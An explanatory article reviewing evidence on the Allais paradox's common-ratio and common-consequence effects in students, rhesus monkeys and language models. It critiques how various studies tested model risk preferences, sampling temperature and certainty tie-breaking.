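These steps do not depend on the shape of the utility function or of the errors. The method also covers the models that Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer, in which the utility of money varies from moment to moment. If each momentary utility function obeys expected utility, the average difference in expected utility between C and D is r times the average difference between A and B, so it has the same sign. Such a person could not truly prefer both A to B and D to C.

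The method still assumes that errors average zero and that response speed depends on the size of the perceived difference in the same way for both options. A student who quickly takes sure payments out of habit would violate the second assumption, and the method would count the habit as a preference.

Eleven repetitions is also a small sample. If someone is exactly indifferent and picks at random, one option will stay level or ahead throughout the running count about 45% of the time. The exact figure for Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' procedure will differ, because they smooth the response times first. Some of the preferences they report are therefore probably due to chance. But people whose choices are partly random should still choose the option they really prefer more often, so chance cannot easily produce a majority for D among people who all prefer C.

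### Six sets of lotteries

The condition held in 89% of cases. The next table shows the percentage of students who preferred the riskier option, among those who met the condition in both choices of a set. The last column shows how many of these students reversed their preference in each direction, inferred from the published test statistics. For set IV, the paper prints set I's statistic by mistake, so those two numbers are inferred from the p-value instead.

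| Set | p | r | Riskier option preferred, C or D | Riskier option preferred, sure payment available | Standard and reverse violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, common ratio | 0.80 | 0.25 | 60.6% | 8.5% | 55 and 6 of 94 |
| II, common ratio | 0.72 | 0.25 | 65.3% | 11.6% | 59 and 8 of 95 |
| III, common ratio | 0.85 | 0.20 | 51.5% | 14.4% | 45 and 9 of 97 |
| IV, common consequence | 0.75 | 0.20 | 52.4% | 36.9% | 19 and 6 of 84 |
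| V, common consequence | 0.86 | 0.14 | 31.1% | 33.3% | 12 and 14 of 90 |
| VI, common consequence | 0.67 | 0.15 | 52.7% | 34.4% | 27 and 10 of 93 |

The common-ratio effect is large in all three sets, at a net 37 to 54 percentage points. In each set, a majority preferred A to B and a majority preferred D to C, though in set III only 45 of the 97 students did both. The common-consequence effect is 15 to 18 points in sets IV and VI and absent in set V. That absence is odd because set V has the highest p of the three, and a higher p went with a stronger common-consequence effect in both the pooled choices and the valuations.

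No two sets share the same p and r, so this is not a connected problem. Sets I and IV have similar values of p and r and similar prizes (21 and 16 francs in Set I, 23 and 17 in Set IV), but their net effects are 52 and 15 points respectively. The small differences in p and r probably explain little of this 37-point gap, since changes of that size moved the common-consequence effect by only a few points in the pooled experiments. The design cannot identify the source of the gap because no student faced both choices, A or B and A or B′, with the same numbers. An attraction to the blend B′ would produce this result, as would anything else that makes B less appealing than B′.

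### The dispute over valuations

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree that error could have produced the older common-ratio results, but they object to the conclusion that McGranaghan and colleagues drew in 2024 from valuations that showed no systematic common-ratio preference. They point out that failing to find a preference does not show that there is none. One of the main tests in the 2024 paper also requires errors in people's stated amounts to be symmetric, so that answers are too high as often as too low.

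They question symmetry using a theorem that their response-time condition must hold whenever errors are symmetric. The condition failed in 10.5% of cases in Zurich, and in 23% to 43% of cases in three earlier datasets. This is weak evidence against symmetry because the theorem concerns a person's true distribution of choices and response times, and with 11 repetitions the condition will often fail by chance for anyone close to indifference. The theorem also concerns errors in choices, which need not resemble errors in valuations. Their other argument, that valuations and choices are known to disagree in systematic ways, is stronger.

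The later experiment by McGranaghan and colleagues answers part of this objection, because the same people's valuations and choices agreed about average behaviour, and the valuations strongly predicted the choices. The valuations also showed a common-ratio preference at values of r like those in sets I to III. The two groups of researchers therefore no longer disagree much about the common-ratio test. They differ more on common consequence, where the average valuation at p = 0.8 and r = 0.2 showed no preference in either direction, but the Zurich students in set IV leaned in the standard direction.

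### Monkeys choosing juice

Few people will make more than a couple of hundred lottery choices. Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, instead tested three male rhesus macaques, who made thousands of choices over several months. Each option appeared on a screen as a set of horizontal bars. A bar's height showed an amount of juice (none, 0.25 ml or 0.5 ml), and its length showed the chance of getting it. The monkey moved a joystick towards one option and received the result about a second later. Every monkey had more than 10,000 training trials before the tests.

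Each monkey took 18 common-consequence tests and 18 common-ratio tests, with probabilities from across the probability triangle. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues counted an outright reversal when a monkey chose the safer option significantly more than half the time in one choice and significantly less than half the time in the other. They found reversals in 9 of the 108 tests (8%), six of them common-consequence tests. One monkey accounted for eight of the nine, all in the reverse direction. The researchers suggest that long experience may have kept the number low.

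They also used a more sensitive measure, equal to half the difference between the share of choices for A and the share for C. By this measure, preferences changed significantly in 22 of the 54 common-consequence tests and 28 of the 54 common-ratio tests, or 46% overall. In 41 of these 50 tests, preferences changed in the reverse direction, meaning the monkeys took more risk when sure juice was available. In the most extreme case, a monkey chose the safer option about 51 percentage points less often when it was certain.

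Errors alone can change the choice shares in a common-ratio test, in monkeys as in people, so the higher figure for that test does not show that monkeys violate the axiom more often there. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues accept that a graded change proves a violation only in the common-consequence test.

They then used a model trained on the monkey's other tests to predict the direction of each change from the problem's probabilities. The model was right in 72% of common-consequence tests and 88% of common-ratio tests. But always guessing each monkey's more common direction would have been right in 61% and 81%, so using the probabilities improved accuracy by only 11 and 8 percentage points.

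Comparing theories is more informative. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues fitted expected utility and cumulative prospect theory to each monkey's choices, using a logit model of error for both, and correlated the predicted changes with the actual ones.

| | Common ratio | Common consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with errors | 0.52 to 0.59 | No change predicted |
| Prospect theory with errors | 0.60 to 0.74 | 0.21 to 0.46 |

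So most of the predictable pattern in the common-ratio test is compatible with expected utility plus error. The common-consequence test gives clearer evidence that the monkeys violated the axiom, although probability weighting predicts those violations less accurately.

The fitted weighting curves were flat near zero and near certainty and steep in the middle, the opposite of the shape usually found in people. In Prelec's formula this means an α above 1, which reverses the inequality behind the common-ratio effect and so predicts a reverse preference at every p and r. A single curve can therefore explain why the results of both tests mostly went in the same direction in these animals. However, the researchers fitted each curve to both tests together. To show a common cause, they would need to estimate the curve from one test and use it to predict the other. They did test the curves on new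 gambles, where prospect theory predicted choices better than expected utility for two monkeys and no better for the third.

Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues also argue that monkeys and people respond similarly to common-consequence problems. They extrapolated from the monkeys' tests to the gambles in 39 human experiments and got the direction right in 32 of them. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 26. But at Allais's own p and r, all three fitted curves predict a reverse common-consequence effect, whereas people usually show the standard one.

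### One die or two

Repeated choices can show that a preference is stable, but not what causes it. In most of the theories that predict both Allais effects, people value each lottery on its own. In salience theory, which Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer published in 2012, people compare the lotteries outcome by outcome and focus most on the largest contrasts. If they do, their choices should depend on whether one die roll settles both lotteries or each lottery has its own die.

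Take Kahneman and Tversky's common-consequence problem with a single hundred-sided die:

| Chance | Riskier lottery | Safer lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| 66% | Common outcome | Common outcome |
| 1% | 0 | 2,400 |

The bottom row has the largest contrast, which favours the safer lottery. The middle row has no contrast, whatever the common outcome is. Salience theory therefore predicts that people will ignore the common outcome and obey the independence axiom.

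With two dice, every outcome of one lottery can occur alongside every outcome of the other. If the common outcome is nothing, the largest contrast is now between 2,500 from the riskier lottery and nothing from the safer one, which favours the riskier lottery. If the common outcome is 2,400, the safer lottery always pays, and the largest contrast is again 0 against 2,400. The person may therefore take the riskier lottery in the first choice and the safer one in the second. A similar argument applies to the common-ratio test, so salience theory predicts both effects with two dice and neither with one. Prospect theory predicts the same behaviour with one die or two, because the chances within each lottery don't change.

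Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Risk and Rationality*, tested these predictions on 283 people in Lausanne, most of them students. Each person made the choices with one die and with two. The table shows the shares of standard and reverse violations, then the net effect in percentage points.

| Test | Two dice | One die |
|---|---|---|
| Common consequence, with a sure payment | 26.7% and 6.0%, net 20.7 | 11.0% and 6.1%, net 4.9 |
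| Common consequence, no sure payment | 25.4% and 6.1%, net 19.3 | 11.0% and 7.7%, net 3.3 |
| Common ratio, no sure payment | 35.0% and 10.2%, net 24.8 | 28.0% and 8.5%, net 19.5 |

(The appendix appears to swap the labels of the two common-consequence choices. The directions here follow the main text.)

Bruhin and colleagues emphasise that in both tests, violations occur with one die, as prospect theory predicts, but are more frequent with two, as salience theory predicts. But using one die instead of two removed about four fifths of the net common-consequence effect and only about one fifth of the common-ratio effect. The latter reduction was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.052).

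This is the best evidence in these experiments against a single cause for both effects. Both should have survived the change to one die if an inverted-S weighting curve were the whole explanation, and neither should have if salience were. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that salience works more subtly in the common-ratio test, but that doesn't explain why so much of the effect remained when salience theory predicts none.

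Another, simpler explanation for the common-consequence result is that people ignore the common outcome. With one die, it has its own column on the screen, where they can see that it is the same for both lotteries. People can't use this shortcut in the common-ratio test. Half the participants also saw tables like this in the two-dice condition, and the results were similar, so the table format alone is not responsible. But with two dice no single column contains the whole common outcome, so the experiment cannot show whether people attend to large contrasts or cancel identical outcomes.

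The effect sizes in the two tests are not directly comparable either. In the common-ratio problems, the riskier lottery always had half the safer one's chance of the better prize, and the safer lottery's chance fell from 90% to 2%, from 80% to 10% or from 70% to 20%. In the common-consequence problems, p ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 and r from 0.34 to 0.40. The comparison between one die and two is sound because each test used the same lotteries for both.

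Bruhin and colleagues also sorted people by the theory that best fitted their choices, which was prospect theory for 38%, salience theory for 34% and expected utility for 28%. The groups seem to reflect real differences between people, because the salience group was the most likely to choose one lottery and then put a higher price on the other. However, the sorting provides little evidence about whether the two Allais effects share a cause, because each theory assumes a link between them.

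### Do the same people show both effects?

If both effects have a common cause whose strength varies between people, people with a large common-ratio preference should tend to have a large common-consequence preference too. Dean and Ortoleva (2015), in *Is it All Connected?*, measured both in 190 people at Brown University, along with nine other habits of economic choice such as impatience and aversion to losses. They used price lists, as McGranaghan and colleagues later did, with Kahneman and Tversky's values for common ratio and Allais's for common consequence. Each person did both tests twice, once with a safer prize of $4 and once with a safer prize of $8.

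The common-ratio measure averaged 10.8% of the safer prize, and the common-consequence measure averaged 8.7%. The averages are similar, but more people showed the common-ratio preference (60%) than the common-consequence preference (45%). The median common-consequence measure was zero.

The correlation between the two measures was 0.30, which is modest but highly significant. Dean and Ortoleva asked separate C-or-D questions for each test, so a shared answer cannot explain the correlation. Noise in the answers probably lowers it. McGranaghan and colleagues estimated that preferences explain 31% of the variation in a single Allais measure. If that figure also held at Brown, averaging two answers would raise it to about 47%, and the correlation between the underlying preferences would be about 0.6.

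Dean and Ortoleva made their own correction, which uses one of each person's answers to filter the noise out of the other. On this estimate, an increase of one standard deviation in the common-consequence measure goes with an increase of 1.7 standard deviations in the common-ratio measure. The standard error is 0.55, so the direction is clear but the size is not. (This figure is a slope, so unlike a correlation it can be greater than 1.)

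They also looked for groups of habits that tend to go together. With three groups, the two Allais effects formed their own group, separate from attitudes to losses and to unknown odds. With four groups, the two effects fell into different groups.

A correlation like this fits prospect theory, in which a more strongly curved weighting function increases both effects. But it could also arise if some people work out expected values and obey the axiom in both tests, while everyone else violates it for unrelated reasons in the two tests. The first group would score zero on both measures and the second above zero on average, so the measures would be correlated across the whole sample. Consistent with this, Dean and Ortoleva also found that people who disliked betting on unknown odds were more likely than those who were neutral about them to show each Allais effect, but the strength of that dislike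 was not related to the strength of either effect.

McGranaghan and colleagues object that measuring preferences at only one p and r per test provides limited information about theories. In their data, the average common-consequence preference reversed at low values of p, but the average common-ratio preference did not. The two preferences could therefore be positively correlated at the canonical values and uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, at other values.

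## What language models do when given Allais-type lotteries

Language models are in some ways ideal subjects for Allais's problems, because they will answer the same question thousands of times and have no memory of earlier answers unless the experimenter supplies them. Nobody appears to have published a test that runs connected problems on a model, though it would be quick and cheap. Two studies gave models some version of Allais's problem. Several others report results on "independence" or the "certainty effect", but their questions are neither common-ratio nor common-consequence tests.

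### Two studies with Allais lotteries

*A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT*, a 2023 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series model text-davinci-003 on the Allais paradox. The model violated the independence axiom in the opposite direction from people, which is called a reverse violation.

The paper concludes that GPT's choices differ structurally from people's and warns developers who use such models to generate human-like data. Whether the result supports this conclusion depends on which lotteries the model faced. The abstract gives no prizes or probabilities and refers only to "the Allais paradox", which could mean the common-ratio or the common-consequence test. In the pooled experiments on people, only 9% made the reverse common-consequence violation at Allais's p and r, so a model that did so reliably would be unusual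 by comparison. With p near 0.5, reverse violations outnumbered standard ones, so the same answers from a model would look fairly human.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) concluded that GPT's decisions were largely rational, and more so than people's. They gave the model budgets to divide and checked whether its decisions were consistent with maximising some utility function. Expected utility theory is stricter, so a model can pass this test and still violate independence.

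A model can also reverse its choice for reasons unrelated to risk. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that one small model, Olmo3-7B Instruct, showed no apparent preference between bets with known and unknown odds, but its choices mostly depended on the order of the options, which the researchers had randomised. If a model always picks the option listed first, and an experimenter lists the safer option first in one choice and second in the other, the model will violate the axiom every time, in a direction determined only by the order.

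In a 2025 audit, Puutio and Do gave four tasks to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek and a model they call GPT-Mini, and collected 1,600 answers in all. In the task with "Allais-type lotteries", the models violated independence 36% of the time on average. The average violation rates in the other tasks were 34% for consistency over time, 33% for the effect of describing outcomes as gains or losses, and 32% for a test based on the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They say these rates closely mirror human data.

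The 36% is close to the pooled human figures of about 42% for common ratio and 38% for common consequence, but very different models could produce it. Suppose a model favours the same side in both choices but picks the other side by mistake 23.5% of the time in each. It then violates the axiom in 2 × 0.765 × 0.235 = 36% of pairs, half in each direction, so its net effect is zero. A model that made only the standard violation, in 36% of pairs, would have a net effect of 36 points. A coin toss would produce violations in 50% of pairs. The abstract reports neither the direction of the violations nor the lotteries, so the audit's result cannot be assigned to either the common-ratio or the common-consequence test.

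The four rates are also too close to rank. If the answers were divided evenly among the tasks, each task received 400, and each rate has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The error would be larger if detecting one violation took two answers.

Puutio and Do attribute the violations to pretraining, in which models learn to predict the next piece of text. Similar violation rates in four chat models are weak evidence for this, because developers had also trained all four to be useful assistants. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) points to this later training instead, reporting that several human-like biases emerge when developers train a model to follow instructions.

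### A test with an obvious answer

Tak and colleagues explicitly tested the independence axiom, along with the three other conditions for expected utility (completeness, transitivity and continuity). They used models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, some of which can write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer.

For independence, the researchers compared a model's choice between two lotteries with its choice after they had mixed both with a third. Their published example of a mixed pair is:

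- a 67% chance of $30 and a 33% chance of $10
- a 67% chance of $20 and a 33% chance of $10

The original choice is therefore between a sure $30 and a sure $20. In the notation used for people, $10 takes the place of winning nothing, H is $30, M is $20 and r is 0.67. Option B pays the high prize for certain, so p = 1.

This is technically a common-ratio test, but it cannot distinguish between theories. Probability weighting produces a common-ratio effect only if w(pr)/w(r) is greater than w(p). Here p = 1, so both sides equal 1 and there is no effect for any weighting function. Loss aversion, disappointment and simplicity preferences, at their usual parameter values, also predict the larger prize in both choices. A model can fail the test only by choosing $20 over an equally likely $30, or by giving an odd answer such as "Indifferent", which the prompt allows.

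Language models may give odd answers. In one published transcript, Qwen3-8B is offered a choice between $20 and $30. Most of its thinking is about whether an AI can receive money at all. It concludes that the right response is "Indifferent", but then answers with the $30.

The prompt also instructs the model to maximise its monetary gain. Tak and colleagues explain that they needed a known ranking of the lotteries to construct valid mixtures. Their continuity test does need one, because it uses one lottery that is better than a third and one that is worse. A test of independence does not, because it checks whether two choices are consistent, whatever the original preference was. With this instruction, even Kahneman and Tversky's problem would test only arithmetic. The riskier options, B and D, have expected values of 3,200 and 800, against 3,000 and 750 for the safer ones, so a model that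 followed the instruction would choose B and D and pass.

Models that could think complied with the four axioms more often, and Tak and colleagues warn that models without thinking often fail basic requirements of rationality. This is useful evidence about careless errors, but it doesn't show whether either group has a common-ratio or common-consequence preference. The independence score also combines the two choices into one rate, which hides the direction of any violation.

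### Other near misses

*Instructed to Bias* tested a "certainty effect" that it traces to Kahneman's work. In the control condition, a model chose between two risky lotteries. In the treatment condition, the lottery with the lower expected value became a sure payment of that amount. A model that switched to the sure payment counted as biased.

However, an expected-utility maximiser who is slightly cautious would also switch. For example, someone whose utility is money raised to the power 0.9 would take the 4,000 gamble in Kahneman and Tversky's scaled-down choice, because a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 349 units of utility and a 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 337. If a sure 750, which is the expected value of the 25% chance of 3,000, replaces that chance, the person switches to it because it is worth 387 units. *Instructed to Bias* assumes that utility theory tells rational agents to maximise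 expected value, and on that assumption any switch looks like an error.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report that twelve models violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which they call "independence". Under this rule, adding a third option should not change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. They described investments by expected return and standard deviation, and found that adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model favoured one of the others. The result does not bear directly on the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of lotteries.

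### Kahneman and Tversky's questions without the Allais problems

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, the largest of these studies, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave sixteen questions, mostly from psychology, to twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, released between 2022 and 2024. Each model answered each question 100 times. None of the questions is a common-ratio or common-consequence pair, although two come from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, where the standard common-ratio problem appeared.

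The table lists the six questions about preferences. The last column shows how often each of the four largest models gave the typical human answer, in the order GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B.

| Question | What the model chooses | Human-like answers |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing sensitivity | A sure or risky gain after receiving $1,000, then a sure or risky loss after receiving $2,000 | 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% |
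| Loss aversion | Whether to accept an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | 0%, 66%, 88%, 0% |
| Probability weighting | A 0.1% chance of $5,000 or a sure $5, then the same choice with losses | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Narrow framing | Whether to drive five minutes to save $5 on a cheap or an expensive calculator | 81%, 0%, 100%, 100% |
| Ambiguity aversion | A bet with known odds or one with unknown odds, on each of two colours | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% |
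| Hyperbolic discounting | $100 today or $110 tomorrow, then the same choice a month later | 0%, 100%, 100%, 93% |

The question on diminishing sensitivity looks most like an Allais problem, because it consists of two choices that are related in a way the wording hides. In both, the model ends up with either $1,500 for sure or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Someone who takes the sure option in one and the gamble in the other is responding to whether the outcomes are described as gains or losses. That contradicts expected utility theory if utility depends on total wealth. But neither choice is formed by mixing the other's lotteries with a common third lottery, so someone who measures utility in gains and losses could answer this way and still obey the independence axiom.

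The first choice in the probability-weighting question has the form of A or B, with M = $5, H = $5,000 and p = 0.001. The second choice replaces the gains with losses, so the question is not a common-ratio test, which would need a scaled-down choice between C and D. People tend to gamble on the tiny chance of a gain and pay to avoid the tiny chance of a loss. None of the four largest models gave this pair of answers in 100 attempts. This was the only question about the overweighting of small chances, which is half of prospect theory's account of how people treat probabilities.

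Ambiguity aversion comes closest to a violation of independence. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture. A person who strictly prefers the known urn whether betting on red or on black must think that each colour has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible. Extensions of the independence axiom to unknown odds rule out this pair of preferences. All four models chose the known urn for both bets in every answer. But the prompt offered no way to answer "indifferent", so a model that treated the unknown urn as 50:50, making the bets equally good, still had to choose and could pick the known urn twice without contradiction.

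### What a fitted weighting curve predicts

Tak and colleagues also estimated how models weight probabilities. They used a more flexible version of Prelec's curve,

w(q) = exp[−β(−ln q)^α],

and assumed that a gain of x dollars has utility x^ρ. With thinking on and no emotional prompting, the fitted curve for Qwen3-4B was close to a straight line, and ρ was close to 1. A model like that nearly maximises expected value, so it should pass both Allais tests.

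When the prompt told the model to act afraid, the curve became strongly convex, so that even a high chance of winning received a low weight. What this implies for the two tests depends on which parameter changed. Write x for −ln p and y for −ln r. After taking logarithms and dividing by β, the condition for a common-ratio effect becomes

(x + y)^α < x^α + y^α.

This is true when α is below 1 and false when α is 1 or more. Because β cancels, the direction of the common-ratio effect depends only on α. The common-consequence effect also depends on β. For example, α = 1 and β = 2 give the curve w(q) = q², which produces a common-consequence effect but no common-ratio effect, the opposite of the asymmetry in people.

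The curve was fitted to certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that a model treats as equal to a lottery. These cannot settle the matter. For a lottery that pays G with probability p, the formula for the certainty equivalent S is

S = G × exp[−(β/ρ)(−ln p)^α].

If α is 1, the price a model puts on such a lottery depends on β and ρ only through their ratio. A model with β = 2 and ρ = 1 would value every such lottery at p² × G, and so would one with β = 1 and ρ = 0.5. But the second model obeys expected utility theory, with a curved utility function, so it would pass the common-consequence test that the first one fails.

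The range of probabilities is another limitation. In the choices between a gamble and a sure amount that Tak and colleagues describe in detail, the chance of winning was between 30% and 70%. If they estimated the curves from similar lotteries, the curves' shape near certainty, which matters for Allais's common-consequence problem, is an extrapolation.

### Are stronger models more consistent?

Studies seem to disagree about which models answer more rationally. Bini and colleagues found that newer models were about 23 percentage points less likely than older ones to answer preference questions rationally, and 27 points more likely to answer them like people. Larger models were about 33 points less likely to answer rationally than smaller ones from the same generation. Tak and colleagues, by contrast, found that thinking models complied better with the axioms. *Revealed Rationality* (2026),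 which proposes using such axioms to evaluate and train models, cites work from 2025 in which larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility.

Much of the disagreement comes from the questions. Bini and colleagues' results are averages over six questions, only one of which is close to a test of independence. Bini and colleagues also define "rational" narrowly. In the question on diminishing sensitivity, a model counts as rational only if it takes the sure option both times. They class taking the gamble both times as "other", although expected utility theory allows it. A model could therefore become less "rational" without violating expected utility theory more often. Six questions are also very few for estimating a general trend, so the standard errors may be too small.

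The studies also differ in what they count as a stronger model. Bini and colleagues compared models by generation and size. Their prompt asked for the choice first and then a brief explanation, which left the model little room to calculate before choosing. Tak and colleagues compared models that think with models that don't, and one of their more compliant models has only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger models may well imitate human preferences better when they answer immediately, and thinking may well make models of any size calculate expected values.

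Tak and colleagues told models to maximise money in the independence test, but that instruction may not explain the rest. In Bini and colleagues' experiments, a sentence telling models to act as rational investors who use expected utility raised rational answers to preference questions by only about 4 points. On the three questions related to prospect theory, adding a four-step recipe for calculating expected utility gave no further improvement. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid those mistakes, lowered rational answers by about 29 points. Instructions may work better on models that think before answering, but these experiments don't show that.

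More recent models mostly follow expected value when they are given one gamble at a time. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models chose a gamble over a sure amount when the gamble had the higher expected value, and how often when the sure amount did. The gambles included losses as well as gains.

| Model | Gamble is better | Gamble is worse | Equal expected values |
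|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5 nano | 100% | 0% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 10% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 54% | 57% |

A model that always followed expected value would pass both Allais tests. In Allais's own problem it would choose B′ and D, each worth 39 million more in expected value than the safer alternative. A violation could still occur when the expected values are equal. The last column shows that every model except GPT-4o mini then leans towards the sure amount, and this preference may or may not persist when both options are risky. An experimenter who used only problems with a large gap in expected value would probably miss such a violation.

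An older model, GPT-4o, behaved similarly when pricing lotteries. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), it priced nearly every lottery that involved only gains or only losses at the lottery's expected value. But a model's prices need not match its choices, as *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports for four newer models.

The size of the prizes could matter too. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured risk premiums (the share of a gamble's expected value that a model gives up for certainty) on gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. The premiums for Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of zero throughout, while four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. The paper doesn't establish why, but suggests the frontier models may be reproducing human behaviour from their training data.

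Growing caution at high stakes is consistent with expected utility theory, since a curved utility function can produce it, but it affects what an Allais test could detect. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem, a model chooses the sure 3,000 only if its premium is above 6.25%, because the gamble is worth 3,200. If the premiums of Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick are equally small for this gamble, both would take the gamble, and the standard violation could not occur. A frontier model might take the gamble when the prizes are a few dollars and the sure amount when they are millions. As with people, an experiment at one level of stakes could easily find no effect where an experiment at another level would find a large one.

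### No matched comparison

No published study appears to have run both Allais tests on the same language model with the same p and r. Neither test seems to have been run directly on the models released in late 2026. The table shows how far the existing studies are from a matched comparison.

| Study | Questions used | What the results show about independence |
|---|---|---|
| *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* | "The Allais paradox" | A violation in the reverse direction, in one model |
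| Puutio and Do | "Allais-type lotteries" | An average violation rate of 36%, direction not given |
| Tak and colleagues | A choice between $30 and $20, with and without mixing in $10 | Fewer errors in models that think |
| *Instructed to Bias* | A risky lottery replaced by its expected value | Nothing direct, because ordinary caution predicts the same switch |
| Bini and colleagues | Six preference questions without an Allais pair | Nothing direct, except possibly through ambiguity aversion |
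| Buchanan and Foster | Investments, with and without an inferior third one | Nothing, because they tested a different axiom |

Combining results from separate studies would not fill the gap, partly because the studies sample answers differently. Buchanan and Foster prove that when a model answers with a single token (a word or part of one), its choices follow the logit model exactly. The difference term in the logit formula is then the model's internal score for one option minus its score for the other, divided by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

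Suppose the scores rise in proportion to expected utility, A scores 2 points above B, and r is 0.25. C then scores half a point above D. At a temperature of 0.5, which Bini and colleagues used, the model picks A over B 98% of the time and C over D 73% of the time. This produces a false common-ratio effect of 25 percentage points but no common-consequence effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid describe this common-ratio bias. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the higher-scored option, so the false effect disappears.

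An experimenter can create or remove an apparent asymmetry between the two tests by changing the temperature. Tak and colleagues eliminated sampling randomness by always taking the highest-scored token. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are harder to analyse at temperatures above zero, because the reasoning also varies between attempts and the logit formula covers only the final token.

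Even the two studies that used Allais lotteries cannot be combined into a comparison, because the 2023 test of GPT-3.5 gives a direction and the 2025 audit gives a rate. It also isn't clear that either study included the common-ratio test.

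## What language models do with probabilities and prices

No published study seems to have run both Allais tests on a language model under matched conditions, but several have measured things the tests depend on. Some looked at how models treat sure payments. Option A is a sure payment in both tests, so a special preference for certainty should affect both. Others estimated how models weight probabilities, and the shape of the weighting curve can change the result of one test without changing the other.

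### Two ways to favour a sure payment

Suppose a model follows expected value, except that it takes a sure payment unless the gamble is worth at least 10% more. With Kahneman and Tversky's p and r and a sure payment of 3,000, the high prize must reach 3,750 for the model to take D over C, 4,125 to take B over A, and 5,250 to take B′ over A. The last figure is so high because B′ has only a 20% chance of the high prize, so the prize must rise a lot to bring the gamble's expected value to 10% above the sure payment. The common-ratio measure is therefore 375 and the common-consequence measure is 1,500. A fixed premium for certainty predicts both effects, but with a larger common-consequence effect, which is the opposite of the average result in people.

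Alternatively, a model might use certainty only to break ties. It would then require a high prize of 3,750 in all three choices, and every measure would be zero. If the high prize were exactly 3,750, the model would always pick A. If it also picked at random between C and D, both tests would show an effect of 50 percentage points. This would still not be a violation, because expected utility theory allows someone who is indifferent to pick either option.

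In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) offered OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 three options in purely symbolic form: 0.5 points for sure, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points. The models could call the options equally good, and did so in 396 of 400 answers. When Payne required a choice, they picked the sure option in all 399 valid answers. This looks like a tie-break, and o3 called it "a natural tie-breaker" in one answer.

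*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* includes choices without ties, which can distinguish the two rules. In a stock-trading version of its task, a model could buy a stock that was equally likely to rise or fall, or keep its money. When each question came in a separate prompt, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 bought almost every stock with a positive expected return and never bought when the expected return was zero. If they had required a premium of any size, they would also have refused some of the stocks with a positive expected return.

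Even the way a model breaks ties depends on the format. In the version with abstract gambles, GPT-5 nano took 14% of tied gambles when it saw them one at a time and 44% when it saw them all in one prompt. It took at least 99% of the better gambles in both formats.

Llama 4 Maverick behaved differently, taking only 32% of the gambles that were better than the sure amount and 23% of those that were worse. This suggests a strong preference for certainty, although none of the theories the researchers tried fit its choices well.

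Prospect theory best fitted the choices of eight of the nine models in the *psychophysics* experiments, but this is not evidence for either Allais effect. Every gamble was 50:50, and the fitted parameters described the value of money, loss aversion and randomness. For gains, such a model is expected utility with errors. The loss-aversion estimates for GPT-5 nano were between 1.005 and 1.04, where 1 means that losses and gains count equally. Any value above 1 makes a model lean against a tied gamble between a gain and a loss, so these estimates may only reflect how the model broke ties.

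### Wording matters most when the options are tied

Payne also gave five models the three options in the form of stories. In one story, a coach chooses between a cautious strategy and two riskier ones. Each story had a gain version and a loss version with the same numbers. The table shows how often the models took the sure option.

| Story | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
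| Career change | 42% | 87% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |

Even among the versions about gains, the share varied by 47 percentage points. If an experimenter changed the story between the two choices, a difference that large could hide an Allais effect or create a false one. If the story stayed the same, a strong preference for the sure option would lead models to choose A often in both tests, but we can't tell from these results how they would choose between C and D.

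The stories may also have changed what the outcomes were worth. In the loss version of the championship game, the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, so keeping the deficit from growing by another half point is useless. A coach might gamble there because of the score rather than the word "loss".

Payne found no systematic difference between models that reason before answering and models that don't. This is not very surprising, because all three options have the same expected value, so a model has to choose among them on some other basis.

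### Three choices fit many curves

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of lotteries, each in a gain version and a loss version. The options had different expected values, and all three pairs resemble parts of Allais problems.

| Pair | Expected values | Matching choice |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100, or 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 | C or D |
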